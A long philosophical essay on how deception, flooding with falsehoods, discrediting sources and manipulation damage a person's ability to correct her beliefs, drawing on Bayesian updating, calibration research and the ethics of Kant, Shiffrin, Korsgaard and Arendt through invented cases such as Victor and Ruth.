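# Damaging another agent's ability to correct its beliefs: deception, flooding with falsehoods, and why they are wrong

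## What it means to damage an agent's ability to correct its beliefs

People often form false beliefs, and they correct many of them by ordinary means, such as looking again, asking somebody, or noticing that two of their beliefs cannot both be true. A deceiver can give a person one false belief and leave these means intact, in which case the belief lasts until she next meets good evidence. He can also damage the means themselves, so that good evidence no longer corrects her beliefs. Philosophers have argued about lying since antiquity, but they have written much less about damage to the means of correction, and that work is spread across the theory of knowledge, political thought and the ethics of manipulation.

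Agents need to be able to correct their beliefs because nobody is right about everything. In *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (Nautilus, 2013), the physicist David Deutsch takes this point from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that every source of knowledge sometimes leads people into error. Popper therefore wanted to replace the question of which sources are best with "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" If he was right, an agent's prospects depend less on how many of its current beliefs are true than on whether it can find out which ones are false. An agent has epistemic integrity when its capacity to form, weigh and correct beliefs in response to evidence is in working order.

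### Updating, likelihood ratios and calibration

Updating means changing how strongly one believes something when new evidence arrives. Bayes's rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, fixes the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

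The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality figures. Slightly under 1% of the Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, and those who died were about ten times as likely to be 75 or older as those who lived. So learning only that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older raises the odds that this person died about tenfold, and the probability rises to about 8%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and evidence with a ratio below 1 lowers them.

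Very few people do this calculation in their heads, but it is useful because it separates the evidence a person receives from how strong she thinks that evidence is.

Calibration is the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard definition: of all the statements to which a well-calibrated person assigns a probability of 80%, 80% turn out true in the long run. If only 70% do, she is overconfident, and if 95% do, she is underconfident. The paper's review of experiments found overconfidence in most tasks. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 98% of the time, the figure fell outside them in 20 to 50% of cases. Weather forecasters did much better. Since nearly everyone falls short of perfect calibration already, "damage" has to mean making an agent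 worse at correcting itself than it was.

### One lie and three kinds of listener

Suppose a claim is true, and a woman thinks it is as likely to be true as false. She trusts a source that is nine times as likely to affirm or deny a claim when that answer is correct as when it is wrong. The source then lies to her and denies the claim. Her odds that it is true fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so she now gives the claim a 10% probability.

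This planted false belief is easy to undo. An honest report from another source of the same quality multiplies her odds by nine, which brings her back to even odds. A second such report brings her to 9:1, or 90%. The reports must be independent, however. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy.

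But suppose someone has also persuaded her that these other sources are worthless, or that they are hostile and tend to assert falsehoods. The honest reports are the same as before, and only the ratio she assigns to them is different.

| What she takes each honest report to be worth | After the lie | After one honest report | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 (good sources) | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
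| 1 (worthless sources) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1/9 (hostile sources) | 10% | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.015% |

If someone who has been lied to thinks honest sources are worthless, their reports won't correct her false belief, however many she hears. If she thinks the sources are hostile, their attempts to help will push her further from the truth. Her calculations are correct in both cases, so it is hard to say exactly what has gone wrong with her. Mona Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, treats a failure to respond to evidence as a malfunction, like those of biological traits whose proper function depends on their inputs. Nguyen stresses that a person can follow good intellectual practice and still go further astray because she has absorbed bad beliefs about whom to trust.

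In the example, her belief stays at 10% only if she exempts the liar from her distrust. The same is true of Nguyen's "echo chamber", whose members trust one another highly and have learned to discredit everybody outside. If she distrusted every source alike, the liar included, she would have to undo the change that the lie caused. She would return to 50%, and no report could shift her. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, in *Truth and Politics* (1967), thought the surest long-term result of brainwashing was this kind of cynicism, which refuses to believe any truth, however well established. Arendt says people have often noticed this and gives no data, but the arithmetic explains her further remark that the trouble has no remedy, since any remedy in the form of a report would have a ratio of 1.

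In practice, people are rarely so certain about their sources that the ratio cannot change. The woman might check a few reports against things she can see for herself, and so get higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable a source (or her own reasoning) is. The damage is deep when the deceiver has also undermined her ability to make such checks.

Over many claims, thinking the sources worthless also does a different kind of harm from thinking them hostile. Suppose half the claims she hears about are true, she starts each at even odds, and the sources are as good as before. If she thinks the sources are worthless, she stays at 50% on every claim and learns nothing. Because half the claims are true, she is still perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test would not detect the problem. She lacks what Lichtenstein and colleagues, following the forecasting researcher Murphy, call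 resolution, the ability to sort claims into groups that turn out true at different rates. If she thinks the sources are hostile, she sorts the claims as well as anyone but with the labels reversed, so 90% of the claims she puts at 10% are true. Feedback could in principle recalibrate her.

### Planting a belief and damaging a capacity

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, describes a lie as designed to "insert a particular falsehood at a specific point" in a system of beliefs. The liar has to make the falsehood fit the truths around that point. Arendt argues that these surrounding truths also help people detect the lie. A particular lie tears a hole in the fabric of facts, and someone will notice the hole or the patch as long as the rest of the fabric is whole. When liars replace the fabric itself, she argues, people lose "the sense by which we take our bearings in the real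 world" rather than coming to believe the lies.

Convincing someone that "those sources are hostile" plants a false belief, as any successful lie does, but this belief also affects how much weight he gives later reports, including reports on subjects the deceiver never mentioned. It is also hard to correct, because the people best placed to correct it are the people it discredits. The distinction isn't sharp, since any lie about a third person's honesty does a little of this. And lowering someone's trust in a source is damage only if the source deserved that trust. Truthfully telling a man that his financial adviser is a crook improves his ability to correct his beliefs.

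### Four things a deceiver can damage

To correct a belief, an agent needs evidence, a fair weighting of its sources, some trust in its own judgment, and the time and attention to check. A deceiver can interfere with any of these.

The most obvious target is the agent's supply of information. A censor cuts it off, and someone who hides a page of the newspaper does the same on a small scale. The supply can also run short without a deceiver. Nguyen calls a network that leaves out relevant voices an "epistemic bubble", and imagines getting all his news from reliable professors of aesthetics, who keep him up to date on opera and ballet while he misses that his country is sliding into fascism. He thinks bubbles are fragile because people who simply haven't heard something have no reason to dismiss it when they do. Not every restriction does damage. Judges keep prejudicial evidence from jurors,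 and Matheson and Lougheed, in *Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, report Alvin Goldman's defence that this helps jurors reach the right verdict.

A speaker can damage an agent's ability to correct its beliefs by changing how much weight it gives to other sources. Nguyen draws on a study by Jamieson and Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose constant attacks on the "mainstream media" gave listeners a reason to discount whatever they might later hear from it. A speaker can attempt the same thing in one sentence. Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) describes asserting something while warning that others will say the opposite, so that the hearer treats their evidence as already dealt with. In a book chapter of the same title, Begby holds that hearers then cannot use the contrary evidence to correct their beliefs, and that they may be rational in this. Butzer (2024),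 in *Against Evidential Preemption*, disagrees. A stranger who says "others may tell you it is four o'clock, but I tell you it is two" has given the hearer a reason to trust her less. When a law professor gives such a warning about a legal question, it rightly carries weight, but Butzer thinks this is entirely because of the professor's known expertise. Butzer seems right about what hearers ought to do, though he grants that such warnings often work on them anyway.

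An agent can also lose trust in itself. Memory and perception are sources of evidence, and a person can come to give them a likelihood ratio of 1, which means treating them as no evidence either way. This may happen to a wife whose husband keeps insisting that she misremembers events she remembers correctly. If she also doubts her ability to weigh evidence, good outside sources will not help her, because she has to judge which sources are good.

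Finally, checking takes time. Matheson and Lougheed quote the philosopher John Hardwig, who admitted that if he tried to verify everything himself, he would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A deceiver can exploit this lack of time without discrediting anyone, by flooding the audience with so many false, contradictory or irrelevant messages that it can no longer pick out the reliable ones.

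### Lying and its neighbours

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of lying is making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending them to believe it. On this definition, a lie can fail to deceive, and can even turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there.

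Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, by any means. An attempt that fails to cause one is not deception. A person can deceive without words, as in Kant's example of a man who packs his bags as if for a journey in order to catch a thief. A person can also mislead by saying something true. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her old boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him last night.

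Damage to a person's ability to correct her beliefs fits these definitions of deception badly. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A person who has stopped believing anybody may lack a true belief on the question at issue without holding a false one. Chisholm and Feehan count causing the loss of a true belief as "negative deception", while Mahon replies that keeping someone ignorant is not deceiving him. Some philosophers also require the deceiver to work through evidence. On their view, a man who drugs another into believing in vampires has not deceived him, though he may well have wrecked the other's judgment.

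Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, is speech without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits him, true or false, and conceals only his indifference. Frankfurt's example of the closely related "humbug" is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divinely guided Founding Fathers because he wants to look like a patriot, and does not care what his audience believes about American history. Frankfurt calls bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying because someone who asserts things without regard to the facts may lose the habit of attending to them. He means the speaker's habit, however, and it does not follow that the audience loses it too.

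Manipulation is influencing someone by tricking them, pressuring them or bypassing their reasoning, as distinct from coercing or rationally persuading them. Philosophers dispute the exact definition. A salesman can manipulate a tired couple without saying anything false, by keeping them in the showroom until they sign.

Disinformation is misleading content that someone spreads in order to mislead. Wardle and Derakhshan, in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe, define it more narrowly as false content whose makers intend harm. Hayward (2024), in *The Problem of Disinformation*, objects that well-chosen truths can also mislead. For example, a campaign could circulate genuine reports of vaccine injuries without ever giving the number of doses. Hayward also warns that people who combat disinformation without first checking whether the claims are false may suppress inconvenient truths, and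 that an institution may be at fault when the public distrusts it.

Epistemic autonomy is governing one's own beliefs. On some of the accounts that Matheson and Lougheed survey, this means relying on one's own faculties and taking nobody's word for anything. On others, it means depending on people in the right way, like a patient who cannot read a scan but has good reason to believe the radiologist. If autonomy is independence, then teaching a person to reject all testimony makes her more autonomous, which is hard to accept in the case of the woman who stays at 50% forever.

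### Which agents, and what is in dispute

The word "agent" covers more than individual people. Arendt writes of whole nations that orient themselves by a web of deceptions, and Nguyen treats poor coverage as a flaw in a network, which can occur even when every member is reliable. On some views, the word also covers AI systems. The traditional definition of lying rules out lying to anything one takes to be a non-person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives robots, goldfish and dogs as examples. But the traditional definition of deception applies to anything that can have beliefs, so whether one can deceive an AI system depends on whether it has beliefs or states close enough to them.

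It is unsettled whether damaging an agent's ability to correct its beliefs is a separate wrong or only an efficient way of causing many false beliefs. If it is separate, its wrongness must be at least partly due to something other than the false beliefs that result. It is also unclear whether this damage happens to real people and how long it lasts, since changing a ratio in a table doesn't show that people are affected in the same way. Where it does happen, someone may be responsible, but responsibility is hard to assign when the falsehoods come from a crowd or from a machine that has no intentions.

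## Why deceiving someone wrongs them

Nearly everyone agrees that deceiving people is usually wrong, but philosophers give different reasons why. A reason that explains why an ordinary lie is wrong may not explain why it is wrong to damage a person's ability to correct her beliefs. Two invented couples make the comparison easier.

Tom tells Anna that he has paid the electricity bill, but he has spent the money on himself. It is the only lie he tells her, and she will believe the supplier's reminder when it arrives.

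Over a year, Victor convinces Ruth that every bank, friend and newspaper is corrupt, though he doesn't believe this himself. He mostly tells her true stories, such as one about a bank fined for cheating its customers, and lets her draw the conclusion. He never lies to her about any bill, but when the bill reminder arrives, she throws it away because she thinks it is a fraud.

Most people would probably judge Victor more harshly than Tom, but perhaps only because his conduct will harm Ruth more. If he has done a different kind of wrong, his conduct should be wrong in a way that no number of lies like Tom's would be. In a lucky version of the story, Victor pays all the bills on time and Ruth never needs any of the people she distrusts. She loses no money and misses nothing she wanted. If a theory implies that Victor does nothing wrong in the lucky version, then on that theory his conduct in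 the original story is wrong only because of its results.

### Harm to the victim and to everyone else

People act on their beliefs, so someone with a false belief is likely to act against her own aims. Anna thinks Tom has paid the electricity bill, so she spends what is left on a train ticket and then has to find the money for the bill. On the harm account, a lie is wrong because of results like this. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), described a wider harm. He thought any untruth makes human assertion a little less trustworthy, and that most of what is good in social life depends on people being able to rely on what others tell them. Sissela Bok argued similarly in *Lying* (1978), comparing trust to the air and water that a whole community shares. She also argued that liars misjudge the harm they do because they seldom consider a lie from the deceived person's point of view.

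Kind lies are a problem for this account. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, concentrates on cases where someone lies to a person for her own good, because nothing is wrong in these cases apart from the lie. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results alone, can object to such lies only if they usually fail to do good. Korsgaard thinks most consequentialists would say they do usually fail, because people are usually the best judges of what is good for them. But consequentialists also need there to be discoverable facts about what is good for people. In that case some people should become experts on those facts, and there is no reason to expect everybody to be the expert on her own life. Utilitarians reply that the good is pleasure or satisfied desire, and that each person can tell when she is pleased. Korsgaard answers that knowing this doesn't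 mean she knows what will please her in the future, or how to get it.

Bok's remark about misjudged harms gives the consequentialist a better reply. Tom is likely to be a bad judge of when a lie would help Anna whenever the lie also suits him. This supports a rule against kind lies even if Anna is no expert on her own good, but it doesn't explain the feeling, which Korsgaard also mentions, that one owes the other person an apology even for a justified lie.

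On the harm account, Victor does far worse than Tom because he leaves Ruth open to his own falsehoods and to everyone else's mistakes, and she may make bad decisions for years. Bok describes a society whose members cannot tell truthful messages from deceptive ones. They would ignore a warning about a poisoned well unless they could confirm it themselves. Ruth alone is in this position, even though most people around her are honest.

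But this is still more of the kind of harm that Tom did. In the lucky version Victor does hardly any of it, and a consequentialist can say only that he exposed Ruth to a serious risk, as a man would if he secretly cancelled her house insurance. The consequentialist could also count the ability to find things out as good in itself, since Korsgaard notes that some philosophers think a good life must include knowledge. Then Victor has harmed Ruth even in the lucky version. But this assumes that the ability has a special value, and a theory of why deception is wrong ought to explain why it does.

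Mill's wider harm doesn't quite fit Victor's case either. Lies make speakers less trustworthy, but Victor makes Ruth trust the banks less without making them any less trustworthy. This is a great loss to her, though it hardly affects the general practice.

### Arendt on constant lying

Arendt argues that people whose government lies constantly lose the sense by which they tell truth from falsehood, a harm that no single lie could do. This is a causal claim about politics, and it doesn't explain why lying is wrong. It also needs evidence, since people who live under constant lying might instead become gullible, or get good at inferring the truth from what officials say. To prove it, one would have to show that people had become worse at telling true claims from false ones, including claims from honest sources. A survey showing that they trust nobody wouldn't be enough, because they would be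 right to distrust a government that always lies.

If Arendt was right, a thousand lies do more than a thousand times the harm of one, because some harm appears only when lying is widespread. A consequentialist could then hold that only harm matters and still point to a harm that constant lying does and Tom's lie doesn't. But Ruth is not an example of what Arendt had in mind, because she still believes Victor and has firm opinions about everybody else.

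### Betrayed trust

When Tom falsely tells Anna that he has paid the bill, he invites her to take his word for it. She does, so she doesn't check. He has used the trust he asked for to mislead her, and that betrays her whether or not she loses any money. Bernard Williams defended a view of this kind in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). It makes sense of a case in Alexander Pruss's *Lying, Deception and Kant*. A woman hiding in the bushes from a man with a shotgun props her hat on a stick a yard away so that he will miss her. She means to deceive him, but she hasn't told him anything or committed herself to anything, and Pruss thinks the gunman would have no right to feel betrayed.

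But people can deceive those close to them in the same silent way. Suppose Tom says nothing about the bill, but seals an empty envelope, addresses it to the electricity company and lets Anna see him post it. Like the woman with the hat, he has asserted nothing, yet he has deceived Anna just as badly as if he had lied. A defender of the trust account can reply that partners trust each other to do more than make true statements, and that Tom has betrayed this broader trust. That seems right, but a partner who forgets to collect a child from school also betrays it. Broader trust therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with deception in particular.

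Victor's case raises the same difficulty. Tom gave Anna his word, and it was false, whereas Victor told Ruth true stories and asked her to take very little on his word alone. If betrayal required a false assertion, Victor would have betrayed Ruth less than Tom betrayed Anna, which is surely false.

The broader kind of trust explains the difference better. Anna can stop trusting Tom when the reminder arrives, whereas Victor has discredited everyone who might give Ruth a reason to stop trusting him. People can normally withdraw their trust when they find out it is misplaced, but Ruth no longer has any way to find out. Tom couldn't do this to Anna by telling more lies about bills, because each one would make her more likely to catch him.

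Williams's two virtues of truth, sincerity and accuracy, also distinguish Tom's case from Victor's. By accuracy he means the care people take to form true beliefs. Tom fails to be sincere. Victor makes Ruth's care useless, even though she takes as much as ever. So someone who explains the wrong in terms of trust can find a difference in kind between the two cases, but mainly where the victim already trusted the deceiver. If an anonymous stranger had done the same to Ruth with leaflets through her door, it would be strange to call it a betrayal, yet she would be no better off.

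### Sincere speech as a channel between minds

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks lying and deceiving are wrong for different reasons. Her book *Speech Matters* (2014) starts from the premise that people need sincere speech because they have no other reliable way to learn what is in each other's minds. Her *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019) restates the argument in reply to eight critics.

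Every moral agent, she holds, must help to preserve the conditions that moral relationships need. One of these is that people can rationally trust each other to say what they think. Even opponents in a conflict need this trust, because without it they can't end the conflict except by force. A liar presents something as true that he doesn't believe, because it suits his purposes. If speakers openly accepted that as a good reason for saying things, nobody could rationally take their word. So the liar acts on a reason that is inconsistent with his duty to help preserve this trust.

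It follows that a lie is wrong even if it deceives nobody and the speaker doesn't intend it to. The wrong of deceiving concerns the accuracy of the hearer's beliefs. The speaker isn't always to blame for a false belief, since a hearer may draw a foolish conclusion from a true statement. Tom does both wrongs, because he misrepresents his own mind to Anna and gives her a false belief about the bill.

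Kate Greasley, one of the eight critics, objects that if the trouble with lies is lost trust, Shiffrin has at best argued for lying convincingly. Greasley and another critic, Nicolas Hatzis, also say that cultures seem able to tolerate a good deal of lying. Shiffrin replies that she isn't making a prediction. If Tom's lie is never discovered, Anna will go on trusting him, but his motive for speaking still removes the rational basis for her trust. Shiffrin thinks the apparent resilience is fading, and she sees a lack of trust behind the failures to deal with climate change and nuclear weapons. But she calls these passing observations, and her argument doesn't depend on them.

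The reply answers critics who want evidence that lies destroy trust, but it doesn't settle how serious the wrong is. Simpson (2015), in a review that shares the title of Shiffrin's book, *Speech Matters*, objects that she writes as though lies could fatally endanger a community, even though she thinks people can rebuild relations with those who have attacked them. If so, they can surely rebuild relations with someone who tricked them. Simpson suggests that the reasons against lying are only pro tanto, meaning other considerations can outweigh them.

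Shiffrin's answer to Greasley doesn't rule this out. She allows exceptions but limits them differently. In his review *Thinkers, Lies, and Freedom of Speech* (2017), T. M. Scanlon quotes her view that a criminal's plan to use a piece of information suspends the duty to be truthful about it.

A misleading truth can give a false picture of what the speaker knows, just as a lie can. Mary did this when she answered a question about Valentino with a true remark about his illness. There is still a good reason to discuss the two separately. On Shiffrin's view, one can judge a lie by comparing the speaker's words with her beliefs, but to judge a misleading truth, one also has to decide how much the speaker was responsible for what the hearer would infer. This difference doesn't show that Tom would have treated Anna any better by misleading her with a true remark.

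If Victor tells only true stories, the argument about lying doesn't apply to him, but what Shiffrin says about silencing applies much better. Christopher Mills, another of the eight, had compared insincerity with silencing, which includes preventing people from getting a fair hearing. Shiffrin thinks silencing is closer to deception than to lying, and she adds to his examples. One can silence a speaker by drowning her out with chants or by unfairly discrediting her, and an audience that thinks she is sincere may still give her no credibility. By this standard, Victor wrongs the bank clerk and Ruth's friends, who tell Ruth the truth and aren't believed. Tom could lie to Anna about a bill every month without silencing anyone, since his lies don't change her opinion of other people.

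Shiffrin can therefore identify a wrong in Victor's conduct that differs in kind from what Tom did, not just in degree. But it would be odd if Victor's main victims were the clerk and the friends rather than Ruth. Explaining the wrong to Ruth requires going back to another of Shiffrin's claims, that understanding the truth about oneself and others is "partly constitutive of being a moral agent" and not a tool for some other moral purpose. If this is true, Victor damages Ruth as an agent even in the lucky version, where she loses nothing else.

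Shiffrin's criticism of "puffery" in advertising supports the same conclusion. Advertisers may legally make grand general claims that they don't believe, on the assumption that customers will ignore them. Customers who do ignore them form no false belief, but Shiffrin still objects to what she calls the "manufactured impotence of speech", which she thinks benefits only sellers. Victor has made Ruth's bank statements impotent in the same way, although they are true.

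### Using another person's reason

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, imagines a man who needs money and knows he won't be able to repay a loan. He also knows nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it. If he makes the promise, he uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting against him".

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes the word "cannot" strictly. Even a lender who doesn't mind losing the money, or who wants the borrower to have it, cannot assent to his false promise. If she sees through the promise and hands the money over anyway, she is either giving him a present or pretending to believe him. To assent to what someone is doing to her, a person must know what it is and have some power over it, and a lie deceives her only as long as she doesn't know it is a lie. The deceiver also treats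 her reason as a tool, because he chooses his words by working out what will get the response he wants.

The deception wrongs her even if he brings about the result she would have chosen. In her other paper, Korsgaard compares him to someone who steals your voter registration card and then tells you that it's all right because he voted for your candidate. Kantians can therefore explain why the deception is wrong even in the lucky version of Victor's story.

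Kantian accounts have more trouble with deceptions that seem innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes young men, lost on a mountain, who secretly follow a hiker who knows the way down. They are too embarrassed to show themselves, so he never gets to choose whether to help them. On Korsgaard's account they seem to use him merely as a means, which some philosophers find implausible. One proposed repair is to say that they use him merely as a means only if he has a right to make that choice, but then a Kantian needs a theory of rights to explain why deception is wrong.

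Surprise parties are a problem for the same reason, since nobody can agree in advance to a surprise. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, answers such objections with an idea from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who applies the test to the fundamental principle on which a person acts, not to every intention he has along the way. Someone who plans a surprise party acts from friendship, and the friend could agree to that. Kahn admits that some people may find this sophistical. They have a point, because a man who lies to his wife for her own good will also say he is acting from love.

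Neither Anna nor Ruth can assent to what her partner is doing, so both men fail the test of possible assent, which gives no reason to judge Victor worse. Kant's other main argument against false promises doesn't distinguish them either. A false promise gets money only because most people don't make false promises, so the man who makes one relies on an exception for himself. Victor does too, because if everybody in Ruth's life taught her that everybody else was corrupt, she would have no reason to go on believing him.

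Kant held that we must respect people's humanity, by which he meant their capacity to choose their ends by reason. Korsgaard says that people ought to treat exercising, preserving and developing this capacity as an end in itself. Victor acts directly against that end, while Tom leaves Anna's capacity much as it was. Korsgaard also quotes Kant's description of the verdict of reason as "always simply the agreement of free citizens", each of whom must be able to object. If reasoning well depends on hearing objections, Victor has damaged Ruth's reasoning by ensuring that she considers no one's objections to what he tells her.

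Korsgaard, however, classes the duty to preserve and develop this capacity as imperfect, so it gives people an end without fixing how much they must do for it. She adds that imperfect duties always come second to perfect ones, such as the duty not to lie. A Kantian who used this imperfect duty to condemn Victor would have to explain how breaking it can be worse than breaking a perfect one. The Kantian might say that ruining someone's capacity is much worse than neglecting to develop it, but that claim needs a separate argument.

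A better explanation starts from what a person needs to be able to consent at all. O'Neill suggests, in a passage that Kahn quotes, that some conditions may be necessary for any genuine consent. Wright (2019), in a doctoral thesis on Kant and truthfulness, describes what looks like one of them. Consent has to be informed, and people can't be well enough informed without access to certain kinds of expert knowledge. Lies that would undermine rational trust in that knowledge therefore block access to something consent requires.

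Tom's lie prevents Anna from agreeing or objecting to one thing, his spending the electricity money, while Victor's influence also affects how Ruth responds to proposals that have nothing to do with him. Suppose that three years later an honest bank offers Ruth a loan and explains all the terms. She doesn't believe the explanation, so she can't make an informed choice, and the bank can't fix this by being more honest. Tom could not do this to Anna however many lies he told about bills. Ruth's loss is real in the lucky version too, because she has lost the ability to give informed consent even if nobody ever asks for it.

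Another reading of Kant, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports a similar conclusion. On this reading, the lender cannot rationally share the borrower's end, because he would have to will both that the borrower never repay him and that he pay his own rent with the money. Tom's lie conflicts in the same way with whatever Anna wanted the electricity money for. Victor's conduct conflicts with almost anything Ruth might want, since she must be able to find out how to get it and to notice when she is going wrong. She could hardly will the loss of that ability while she had any aims.

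Wright is concerned with lies, but Ruth's loss is the same if Victor tells only true stories, or if he is sincere. Suppose he is convinced that every bank, friend and newspaper is corrupt, and warns Ruth because he is worried about her. He is appealing to her reason as honestly as he can, so Korsgaard's complaint that deceivers look for levers to pull doesn't apply to him. Shiffrin allows that a sincere speaker can be at fault for his ignorance or for careless speech, and that one person can silence another without meaning to. So if Victor didn't check his conclusions, he may have wronged Ruth through negligence. But if he was as careful as anyone could ask, it is hard to say that anybody has wronged her, even though she is as unable to correct her beliefs as if he had planned it.

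## Manipulation and epistemic autonomy

Most people would say that Victor manipulates Ruth, at least when he doesn't believe what he teaches her. Whether this adds anything to the charge that he deceives her depends on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) begins with Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan and turns to other tactics. He might nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the drawbacks of the plan or threaten to sulk. He might also gaslight her, which means making her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. Of the entry's ten tactics, only gaslighting affects how Tonya forms beliefs in general. The other nine are ways of getting her to make one choice, so a theory that fits them may fit Victor's case badly.

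### What manipulators do

The common claim that a manipulator bypasses his victim's reason is too narrow if taken literally. It would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as its reputation suggests, but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya thinks about all of them. It would also leave out Victor, because Ruth draws a conclusion from his stories and reasons again when the reminder arrives. Taken loosely, to mean any influence that isn't rational, the claim is far too broad, since it includes gruesome anti-smoking pictures and dressing up for a job interview.

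Joseph Raz came closer when he wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Victor leaves Ruth's decisions about bills to her but changes how she reaches them. More recently, Massimo Renzo has similarly defined manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, definitions of this sort have difficulty specifying which reasons count. If Ruth's reasons depend only on what she believes, she responds to them perfectly, because she believes the company is corrupt and a letter from a corrupt company probably is a fraud. She falls short only if her reasons include facts she has no access to, such as the company's honesty. The definition has to count such facts as reasons, or it implies that Victor hasn't interfered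 with anything.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the victim isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits a surgeon who tells patients that 90% survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, because he knows they will find it more encouraging. It fits nagging and peer pressure less well, because people can't help noticing them.

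Ruth heard all of Victor's stories, but she doesn't know that he selected them or that he rejects the conclusion. She also couldn't easily find out, since he has discredited everyone who might tell her. So Victor can let her hear anything, whereas the surgeon has to hope that nobody gives his patient the other figure.

But people can also openly damage someone's ability to correct her beliefs. Suppose a landlord has to show a tenant the safety records for her building, and sends her 40,000 pages in no order, only three of which matter. She knows what he is doing and why, so on the hidden-influence theory he isn't manipulating her. The tactic still works, because she doesn't have time to read every page.

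Some philosophers distinguish manipulating a person's situation from manipulating her mind. Joel Rudinow gives the example of a malingerer who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him. The malingerer has worked on the officer's beliefs but only on the psychiatrist's circumstances. Similarly, a deceiver who cuts off someone's information or uses up her time works mostly on her circumstances, while one who damages her trust in her sources or in herself works on her mind. So if all manipulation has to work on the victim's mind, much of the damage that deceivers do isn't manipulation.

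Robert Noggle (2025) offers a broader theory, in which manipulators work by inducing mistakes. Trickery leaves the victim with a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted suspicion, as when Iago turns Othello against his wife. A victim of pressure acts against her better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. A parent who buys a new phone to stop a teenager's nagging might be an example, though it isn't clear that all pressure works this way.

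By this standard Victor manipulates Ruth, because her belief that every bank is corrupt is a mistake, even though she reasons well from it. Noggle's theory therefore explains what went wrong in her thinking more precisely than the idea that Victor bypassed her reason.

Someone can also damage a person's ability to correct her beliefs without giving her any false ones, by inducing akrasia, or action against her own judgment. This kind of damage is easy to overlook. Suppose Victor never criticizes Ruth's sister, but sulks for two days whenever Ruth rings her. Ruth still believes that her sister is honest and that she ought to ring her, yet she rings less and less. She would give her sister's evidence its proper weight if she heard it, but she now hears less of it.

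Philosophers who think of manipulation as trickery disagree about what makes an influence faulty. Claudia Mills, like Noggle in his earlier work, held that the manipulator must think the reason he offers is bad. Jason Hanna thinks the reason must actually be bad. If Victor sincerely believes his own warnings, he can't be manipulating Ruth by Mills's standard, but he may be by Hanna's.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work. His 2025 book treats manipulation as a cluster concept with no sharp boundary, so an action counts as manipulation to the extent that it resembles the clearest examples. He thinks the word is a metaphor that likens influencing a person to operating a machine. The metaphor is more or less apt depending on features such as whether the influencer exploits a psychological weakness, gets into the target's head, hides what he is doing, or departs from what people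 would expect in the situation. Victor's conduct has nearly all of these features, and the landlord's has one or two. Cohen's account seems to describe fairly how people use the word. But he also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since much of it only makes social life easier, as when someone tactfully soothes a nervous guest. If he is right, calling Victor a manipulator doesn't settle whether Victor did anything wrong.

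### Whether the victim still chooses

The usual explanation for why manipulation is wrong is that it violates autonomy, a person's control over her own life. Someone who persuades Tonya with good reasons leaves the decision to her, while a manipulator gets the decision he wants in a way she hasn't had a chance to assess. This is why medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent isn't valid if someone manipulated her into giving it, and why manipulating people seems objectionable even when it's for their own good.

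But manipulation can sometimes protect autonomy. Suppose Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because Irving manipulates her. A defender of the autonomy argument can reply that Irving reduces her autonomy briefly but increases it overall, so his action is only pro tanto wrong. This reply is convincing if his influence ends with that decision. It is much less convincing if he keeps her away by persuading her that all her friends are secretly working for her former partner, because she would then have nobody to consult about later decisions, even though she kept to this one.

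Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the wrongness of manipulation and deception has little to do with autonomy. In her view, manipulators usually rely on their victims' ability to choose rather than taking it away, because they want the victim to make a particular choice. Buss also denied that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to be open to manipulation. People manipulate and deceive one another all the time, often harmlessly, and she thought romantic love might even require it.

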